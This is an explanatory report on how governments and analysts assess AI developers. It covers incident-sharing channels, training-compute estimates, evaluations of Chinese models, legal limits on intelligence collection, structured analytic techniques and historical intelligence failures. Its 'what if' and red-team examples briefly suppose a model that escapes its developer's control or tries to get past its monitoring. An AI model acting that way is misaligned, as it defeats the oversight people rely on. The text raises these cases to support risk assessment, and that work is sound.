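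Suppose a developer detects 70% of the serious incidents its models cause abroad, tells its government about 70% of those, and the government passes on 70% of what it hears. The affected countries then learn of about 34% of the incidents (0.7³). If the government passed on everything it heard, the share would rise only to 49%. Faster communication between governments is also limited by when the developer reports. Even with a hotline, the US government could not have warned Australia of the Medicare breach until OpenAI told Washington about it.

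The channel could still be useful when the victim notices first. If a Chinese power company traced an attack to an American AI agent, Beijing could ask Washington whether the attack was deliberate, and Washington could ask the few companies with models capable of it. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if nobody had filed a report. But Beijing might not believe an American official who said the government didn't know.

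### Signs that sharing works

The time between discovering an incident and warning others is fairly easy to measure, but an average can hide long delays. If nine warnings arrive after one day and a tenth after 60, the median is one day and the mean is about seven, and neither shows that one warning took two months. Organisers should publish the slowest cases separately. They should also record when each incident began, so that slow detection can be measured too.

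The share of warnings that recipients act on shows whether the information is useful, if "acting" means something checkable, such as repairing a flaw or adding a test. The number they act on matters too. If recipients act on eight of ten warnings in one scheme and 200 of 1,000 in another, the first has the higher rate, but the second produces 25 times as many improvements.

Participation by smaller developers matters because an attacker can choose the weakest model. If an attack works on 20 companies' models and only the Forum's six members hear about it, the other 14 remain exposed. But adding members also increases the risk of leaks. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six members and 45% with 60. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers. To limit leaks, it could send the exact attack to a small group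 and give everyone else a description and a suggested fix.

A channel between states may go years without a real alert, so officials need to practise using it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long exchanged test messages every hour. Even a practice alert every few months would show whether somebody in the other capital answers, and how long that person takes to reach the companies.

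## Assessing developers that do not cooperate

Sharing schemes and hotlines reach only the developers and governments that agree to use them. To judge a laboratory that gives no access, an assessor has to combine public evidence with whatever intelligence agencies can obtain. Most of the public evidence is a better guide to a laboratory's resources than to what its models can do.

### What each source can support

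Research papers are the easiest source to obtain, and they show which methods a team has mastered and sometimes how much computing power it used. Patents are less useful because most applications stay secret for 18 months, by which time the company will have released several newer models. Job advertisements can reveal plans for a training run, but they reveal little about whether it succeeded. A company that suddenly recruits engineers to run large chip clusters, for example, is probably preparing a bigger training run.

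Customs and sales records show roughly how many chips a country has bought legally, but they miss smuggled chips and those rented abroad, which are never imported. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, that Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

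Satellite images show the size of a data centre and often its electrical substations and cooling equipment, which limit how many chips it can run. They don't show whose models the chips are training, or whether the chips are training anything. But power figures can help check other claims. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a full site would need roughly 670,000 chips. Huawei, a leading Chinese chip maker, expected to produce only 750,000 this year for all of China's AI companies. Unless other Chinese firms supplied most of the chips, it is likely that either much of the site is empty or one gigawatt is its planned size.

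A released model is direct evidence of its developer's minimum capability, because the developer may have a better model that it has not released. A model's answers can also provide clues about how its developer trained it. For example, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sometimes identified itself to users as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or the web pages in its training data may have contained many of them.

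Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers, which can reveal internal test scores and plans that no outsider would otherwise see. Readers usually can't check what the agencies find. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew.

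### Estimating a training run from its chips

An assessor who knows roughly what hardware a laboratory has can estimate the size of its largest training run:

training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training program achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs them at 35% utilisation and trains for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

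An outsider would be unsure of all four inputs:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Operations per second per chip | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 49% |
| Days of training | 45 | 90 | 180 |

The estimate is about 5 × 10²⁴ with every input at its lowest and about 6 × 10²⁶, or 125 times as much, with every input at its highest. But the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶. That is still a twelvefold range, and it includes California's legal threshold of 10²⁶. Knowing the exact number of chips would only narrow it to about eightfold, so an agency gains more from improving several inputs a little than from perfecting one.

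DeepSeek-V3 allows a check on the method. Asia Times, citing DeepSeek's papers, reports that the company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 35% utilisation, that comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

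The two results agree well, so the published chip-hours are plausible for a model of that size. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because DeepSeek supplied both sets of figures. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded model, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens.

### When compute is the wrong measure

The case of Kimi K2.5 suggested that a low compute estimate doesn't rule out a strong model. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of two to five each year. A laboratory whose methods are a year ahead of the assessor's assumptions would then get as much from 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations as the assessor expected from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 2.7 × 10²⁶.

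Chips suited to inference, the running of a trained model, also matter more than they once did. IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that inference played little part in AI development when the United States designed its export controls. Developers now use it to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. They can also let a model do more computation before it answers. The controls mostly exempted Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to inference, so an assessor who counted only restricted training chips could have missed a good deal of useful hardware.

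Distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) complicates the estimate further because another company has paid for part of the work. The FBI, the NSA and CISA said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own ideas.

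Chips still matter a great deal. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, or 8%. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse to give investors, but his claim is consistent with the evidence that Chinese companies go to some trouble to get American chips. An assessor should probably use compute to judge how large a programme a laboratory can sustain, and tests to judge its models.

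### What DeepSeek's papers had already revealed

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Much of this was in public papers. In February 2024 DeepSeek described the reinforcement-learning method it would later use for R1. In May it described two design changes that made its models cheap to run, and in August it described a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips. It previewed a reasoning model in November. A month before the market fell, the V3 paper reported the chip-hours used to train the model.

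An analyst who read these papers could have forecast a strong, cheap Chinese model and guessed that a reasoning model would follow. The papers didn't show that R1 would nearly match OpenAI's o1 only four months after OpenAI announced o1. The public reaction is poor evidence of what intelligence agencies had expected, since the agencies may have warned officials in private.

The most misleading number was DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.6 million, which it got by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many commentators took this as the price of building a frontier model, although DeepSeek had written that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the cost of buying the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1. In September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of that later training at about $294,000. The final runs do seem to have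 been cheap, but the whole programme cost far more.

Which chips DeepSeek used is still disputed. Asia Times covers a US official's claim that the company had used H100s, which US rules bar from China. Nvidia replied that its own review had found lawfully acquired H800s. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in other countries, waited for inspectors to leave, dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched", according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*.

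The official's statement about Inner Mongolia came two months after the smuggling report. It would be stronger evidence if the government had learned of the chips independently, but the public can't tell whether it did. Both Nvidia and the government also had interests at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and the administration was under attack for allowing H200 sales there, as Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* describes.

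### Testing the models directly

If a model is open-weight, governments can avoid many of these problems by running it themselves. CAISI published its first test of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

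How a model compares with its rivals can depend on the choice of test. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, the model beat GPT-5 on one maths test (93.1% to 91.8%) but did much worse on a set of hacking tasks (40% to 73.5%). Results also varied with the language of the questions, as the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

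For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined nine benchmarks using a method from school examinations. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and chose the scores that best fitted the results under this rule:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 13 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

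AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which found a lag of four to seven months for the best open-weight models, also covered V4 Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and V4 Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. On the 32-step simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it was new. But a full attempt with V4 Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so an attacker could afford many more attempts. AISI thinks it probably understated the open models' abilities slightly because it didn't tune its setup for them.

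In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, a week after its release and before Moonshot had published the parameters. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

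The zeros for GLM-5.2 and K3 also come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, whose headline suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness. That explanation would make sense if American companies' safeguards had blocked the answers Moonshot most needed to make K3 good at hacking. K3 did complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a long-run success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and they based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark.

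### A rival marking the exam

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, introduced the September 2025 results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". His department runs CAISI, so readers had reason to question the test's neutrality. The Decoder wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

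CAISI took some sensible precautions when it evaluated V4 Pro. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its setup. It also published findings that favoured DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, on which V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But V4 Pro trailed by about as much on a partly private reasoning test from an outside foundation (46% to 79%), so PortBench alone doesn't explain the gap.

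CAISI's description of DeepSeek's claims is more questionable. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. But CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes a statement in DeepSeek's paper that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months. The company's and the American government's estimates therefore differ by two to five months, rather than the six implied by CAISI's description.

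Chinese sources have their own reasons to prefer a small gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. Such a percentage depends heavily on the tests used. V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on a maths test on which both scored highly, and 34 points behind on PortBench.

AISI's results are a useful check because they come from a different government using different tests. AISI found that V4 Pro was five months behind on short cyber tasks and more than seven months behind on the long attack. Britain is an American ally, so it isn't neutral either. But anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and repeat the public tests, so a biased score is much easier to expose than a biased intelligence report.

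### The limits on spying at home

An uncooperative American laboratory can be harder for the US government to assess than a Chinese one. The main rules for US intelligence collection come from Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which treats most companies incorporated in the United States as "US persons". Agencies may collect information about US persons only for listed purposes and under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The order also bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about US persons' domestic activities.

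The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires the government to get a court order to target an American's communications, by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The NSA could therefore try to intercept Moonshot's internal messages in Beijing, but it couldn't do the same to Safe Superintelligence in California just to find out what its models can do.

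The order does allow agencies to collect public information and anything the company consents to provide. A company that submits a model for voluntary testing gives that consent, so the NSA, which wants access to all models, needs developers' cooperation legally as well as practically. The Brennan Center doubts that this consent is always freely given, because developers fear retaliation.

Civil-liberties groups also worry that agencies can get around the rules. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) objects that agencies can buy intimate data about Americans, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers. An agency could use such data to work out which researchers had moved to a secret project. That would be a poor way to learn about a model, and it would put employees who had done nothing wrong under surveillance.

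The FBI can do more inside the country, especially against foreign spies and crime. In October it arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable. Investigators may learn something about a laboratory's secrets from such a case, but its purpose is to protect the company.

Other agencies can ask for information openly. Under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department can take testimony and inspect companies' books to assess American industry. Lawfare warns that using this part of the act to govern frontier AI exceeds the marginal role Congress intended for it. A narrow demand for facts about computing power and test results would be easier to defend than a general system of regulation, and would leave a record a court could review.

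### When the intelligence chief chairs AI policy

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His appointment puts foreign intelligence and domestic policy under one official. The Force reviews AI risks and incident reporting, and recommends how to improve the federal response under existing law, according to *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar*. Chairing it does not give Clayton any new power to spy on American companies. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that he had received mostly positive reviews in Washington so far.

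The arrangement has advantages. Clayton can see classified reports on Chinese laboratories and ask American companies whether the claims in them are technically plausible. Intelligence agencies also have skills that civilian testers need. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agencies early access, but wanted the Commerce Department involved too. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, argues that the agencies should help assess models but shouldn't control the process, because AI affects far more than security.

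However, companies may become less candid. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate them, also helps lead the Force. A developer that reports an embarrassing failure could reasonably wonder whether the report will go to safety engineers, intelligence analysts or enforcement lawyers. A separate civilian office could receive the reports, as NASA receives safety reports from pilots, and the Force could publish rules on who may see them and for what purpose.

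Clayton's two jobs could also conflict. By law, national intelligence should be independent of political considerations. But as chair he is responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI, and he has said that "the risk of not being first is high". If his analysts concluded that an American laboratory was more dangerous than its Chinese rivals, their finding would support slowing down a company that his policy depends on. Even if he handled it honestly, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he had softened it. An official with no role in AI policy could instead approve assessments of American developers, and analysts could send any dissent directly to the congressional intelligence committees.

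## Checking the analysis against rival explanations and past failures

An analyst who suspects a laboratory of hiding something can usually find evidence that fits, but the same evidence often fits a more ordinary explanation just as well. Agencies therefore train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for stating and testing assumptions. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* justifies them by pointing to incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's companion handbook, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), covers the basic techniques that the agency teaches in its foundation courses.

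### Ways to question a judgement

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down a judgement and everything that has to be true for it to hold. A group that includes outsiders then examines the reasons for believing each assumption and classes it as supported, uncertain or unsupported. Analysts who judge that a laboratory can't match the best models before 2028 might be assuming that it has few chips, uses ordinary methods and has no stolen parameters. If nobody can support one of these assumptions, the analysts look for evidence or state openly that their judgement depends on that assumption.

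High-impact/low-probability analysis suits events that most colleagues dismiss. Analysts define the event, explain why it would matter and describe one or more plausible ways it could happen, including what would trigger each. They then list the signs that would appear as each unfolded and what could stop it.

In "what if" analysis, analysts assume that the event has already happened and explain how it came about. For example, they might suppose that it is June 2028 and a model has been running outside its developer's control for a month, then ask how it got out and what people overlooked. Experts can often describe how this would happen even when they disagree about whether it could.

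A red team plays the opponent and plans what it would do with the opponent's goals and resources. *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* describes this as adversary simulation, which armed forces have long used. Analysts then compare the plan with what they had expected. For AI, the opponent could be a thief, a company avoiding a reporting rule, or a model trying to get past its monitoring.

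### Why a laboratory stopped publishing

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop people from choosing an explanation early and then collecting support for it. If a laboratory's output falls from 40 papers a year to 10, for example, it may be hiding an advance, its research may have failed, or it may have moved its researchers to commercial products.

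Analysts begin by listing the explanations and the evidence in a grid. They then rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The ratings below are invented. The percentages, which are not part of ACH, give the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation were true.

| Evidence | Secret advance | Failure | Commercial shift |
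|---|---|---|---|
| Papers fall from 40 to 10 | +2 (80%) | +2 (80%) | +2 (80%) |
| Laboratory doubles the computing power it rents | +2 (80%) | −2 (20%) | +2 (80%) |
| Almost no senior researchers leave | +2 (80%) | −1 (30%) | +1 (60%) |
| Most job advertisements are for sales staff | −1 (30%) | −1 (30%) | +2 (80%) |
| No major product for nine months | +2 (80%) | +1 (70%) | −2 (20%) |
| Researchers cancel conference talks | +2 (80%) | 0 (40%) | 0 (40%) |

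Next, the analysts remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well. This eliminates the fall in papers, which had made them suspicious. They then add up only the negative ratings, which gives −1 for a secret advance, −2 for a commercial shift and −4 for failure. Under ACH, the explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely, so a secret advance ranks first.

Bayes' theorem gives a different answer because it also takes account of how common each explanation is. Suppose that of 20 earlier falls like this one, 14 followed a commercial shift, four a failure and two a secret advance. Multiplying each base rate by the percentages in its column gives:

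- secret advance: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0123
- failure: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0010
- commercial shift: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0215

Dividing each by the total gives 35% for a secret advance, 3% for failure and 62% for a commercial shift. The evidence has more than tripled the chance of a secret advance, from 10%, but a commercial shift is still more likely. If all three had been equally likely before the evidence, the chance of a secret advance would now be 77%.

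The analysts also check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items. If a single ban on discussing research caused both the missing papers and the cancelled talks, the talks add no evidence beyond the papers. Without the talks, the chance of a secret advance falls to 21%. In the last two steps, the analysts report how likely each explanation is and what future evidence would change their minds. Here, if a major product launch is four times as likely after a commercial shift as after a secret advance, seeing one would cut the chance of a secret advance from 35% to about 12%.

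The explanations can overlap. A laboratory might hide an advance because it plans to sell it, which fits two columns. The analysts should define the first explanation more narrowly, perhaps as "an unreleased model well ahead of any public one", and allow for causes nobody has listed.

### Tests on working analysts

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested ACH on 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used ACH to solve a problem. The others solved the same problem in their own way.

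Every participant had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the captive's language and whether he had a job. If the clues are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives the most likely tribe a probability of 46%.

| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues | 92% | 68% |
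| Considered which clues were most informative | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |

The trained analysts worked more thoroughly but did not get the right answer more often, on a task where random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. One reason may be that so few of them used the population shares, which ACH has no step for. Only five of the 25 also followed ACH's scoring rule, which is to count just the evidence against each tribe. Because the groups were small, the results are compatible with ACH lowering the success rate by about 24 percentage points, raising it by about 29, or anything in between.

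The same 50 people also gave a probability for each tribe. Each person's four figures should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Chance could explain both differences, but neither favours ACH. Adjusting each person's figures to add up to 100% cut the average error by about a third.

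Real intelligence problems are messier, and ACH might help more when the evidence is unreliable. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested this in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online, who judged six cases using informants of varying reliability. The ACH users' answers were no more consistent than the other participants'. The cases had no known right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy, and the participants weren't analysts. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. An analyst who counted the cancelled talks would be making the same mistake.

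Some of the evidence is positive. FAS's *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found reasons to favour more structured methods. But *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covered six experiments and found little or no overall benefit from ACH. The review advises agencies not to make ACH or training in it compulsory. Mandel worked on several of the six experiments, so a replication by a different team would be useful.

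Much less is known about the other techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reported that agencies had done little to evaluate any of them systematically. The poor results for ACH don't show that red teams or assumption checks also fail, because neither uses ACH's scoring rule.

Some training does help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to lay out a problem as a tree of cases. The share who consistently chose the explanation they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose combining forecasting methods with red teams and other structured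 techniques, which would at least add the numbers that ACH leaves out.

### The case for showing the working

Defenders reply that accuracy isn't the only aim. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method for controversial issues where analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, likewise values structured techniques because they force analysts to spell out their reasoning.

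The British experiment gives this reply some support. Dhami and colleagues could check the final conclusion against the earlier working for all 25 trained analysts, but for only 16 of the untrained ones. However, nine of the trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own grid, while the 16 untrained analysts who could be checked were all consistent. The grids in those nine reports would not have explained the conclusions to a reader.

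Transparency still matters a lot for AI, because the assessor may have to convince a minister who can't see the secret evidence, or a company that disputes it. A grid lets a critic challenge a single rating. Agencies could keep the grid but drop the scoring rule, entering base rates and probabilities instead. A reviewer could then check that the conclusion follows from them.

### The Soviet bomb came before the earliest date

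Past failures can show which assumptions to check, but people who know how a case ended tend to think the answer was obvious. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* has a chapter on this hindsight bias. The fair test of a technique is whether it could have exposed the mistake using only what analysts knew at the time.

In July 1949, American intelligence gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the supposed earliest date. That is a more serious error than missing the most probable date, since a forecaster who honestly gives a wide range will often be wrong about the middle of it.

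The estimators assumed that a uranium shortage would hold the programme back, but Soviet mines in Central Asia and occupied East Germany, and mines in Czechoslovakia, were producing more than the Americans thought. The estimators also gave too little weight to spying. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy.

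Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, had defected in Canada in 1945 with evidence of atomic spying. A key assumptions check in July 1949 should therefore have marked "no useful help from spies" as doubtful, even though nobody in Washington could have been expected to know about Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. Analysts doing a "what if" exercise that began with a Soviet test that summer would quickly have considered stolen designs and undiscovered ore. Neither technique would have produced the correct date, but both gave good reasons to bring the earliest possible date forward. The United States had also taken only about three years to get from setting up the Manhattan Project to its first test, without knowing that a bomb would work.

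Chips now play the part that uranium played then, and DeepSeek surprised people who took a shortage of them as a firm limit.

### Weapons work inside civilian laboratories

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed them. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western agencies suspected a violation but didn't grasp its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

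The mistake was to assume that a programme of that size would be recognisably military. Microbiology plants that make weapons look much the same from above as those that make vaccines or animal feed. A red team of biologists asked to hide a weapons programme from satellites might well have put it in a pharmaceutical company. Detecting the programme was harder than it looks in hindsight, because most Soviet microbiology plants were harmless, and agencies that suspected all of them would have had to investigate a huge number of innocent sites.

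ACH could have helped with a narrower question. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Either could have made people sick, but only a leak would explain a cluster of victims downwind of the laboratory. A grid would have shown foreign agencies that they needed to find out where the victims had been, though they might not have been able to get that information at the time. Scientists mapped the victims' locations in the early 1990s and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind.

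### Iraq and the meaning of silence

US intelligence agencies stated in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Karvetski and Mandel recall that one important source, an informant code-named Curveball, had made up his account of working on biological weapons.

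Analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he had weapons to hide, so they could read missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have required them to list other explanations, such as that he had destroyed the weapons but wanted Iran to think he still had them. A key assumptions check could also have revealed how many judgements relied on Curveball, a source controlled by German intelligence whom American analysts couldn't freely question.

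Analysts had good reason to assume that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme much further along than the agencies had believed, and Iraq lied about its biological weapons until 1995. Suppose an analyst in late 2002 put the chance of hidden stockpiles at 80%. Inspectors returned that November and had found none by the following March. If they had a 50% chance of missing real stockpiles, and were certain to find nothing if there were none, the estimate should have fallen to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67%. The analyst should still have thought that Iraq probably had stockpiles, but been much less sure. An analyst who thought inspectors were equally likely to find nothing whether or not the stockpiles existed would have stayed at 80%, however long the search went on.

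An assessor of AI laboratories can easily make the same mistake by treating every gap in a laboratory's publications as a sign of a secret advance. The Soviet cases show the opposite risk, because agencies underestimated the danger in both. They overestimated it in Iraq, so always assuming the worst would have helped in the Soviet cases but made the Iraq error worse.

### What "AI is like nuclear weapons" can support

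When an event has no precedent, people compare it to something more familiar. An analogy can suggest questions and possible mechanisms, but it can also introduce unchecked assumptions. The US Army's *Red Teaming Handbook* includes a tool for deciding whether an analogy is suitable. A simple approach is to write down the question the analogy should answer, then compare the two cases only on the points relevant to that question.

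| Question | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can governments track a scarce input? | Few plants make plutonium or enriched uranium | Few companies make advanced chips | Yes for large training runs, but not for running a copied model |
| Can rivalry make leaders hurry? | Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project | Companies and governments fear falling behind | Yes |
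| Can outsiders detect success? | An explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive debris | A model can pass a test unnoticed inside a data centre | No |
| Can inspectors count what exists? | Each warhead is a physical object | Anyone with the file can copy it | No |
| Who controls it? | Governments | Mostly companies, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model | No |
| Does serious harm usually need an order? | Yes, apart from accidents | An AI agent may cause it while doing an ordinary task | Only for deliberate misuse |

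The third row matters most to an assessor. American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet test within days, so Washington soon learned that its estimate was wrong. If a laboratory secretly trains a model that can take over defended networks, other governments may get no such evidence, and a mistaken estimate could go uncorrected for months.

The American race to build the atomic bomb supports the claim that AI rivals may hurry, but not that any rival is close, because the competing German programme turned out to be far behind. The 80 years without nuclear war also can't serve as a base rate for AI, because they reflect deterrence between a small number of states with known arsenals.

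The best comparison may depend on the question. If the question is whether inspectors could verify a ban, the Soviet biological programme is closer to AI than the bomb is. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and a data centre can train a customer-service model or one that breaks into power stations, so inspectors have to see what is going on inside.

Before using an analogy in an assessment, the analyst should rewrite it as a claim that makes sense without the comparison. For example, "AI is like nuclear weapons, so we can control it" becomes "few companies make the chips needed for the largest training runs, so governments can track most of those runs". Readers can check the second claim against sales records and smuggling cases, and it doesn't imply that governments can control models people have already downloaded.

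## Estimating probabilities with experts and pathway models

A risk without precedent has no past frequency from which to estimate its probability, so assessors usually use a pathway model instead. They split the harmful event into steps, estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Nuclear engineers developed this approach before any American power reactor had killed a member of the public. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

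### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two failures are independent and both have to happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If they are independent and either is enough, the chance is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). An event tree starts with a mishap and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard could hold or fail.

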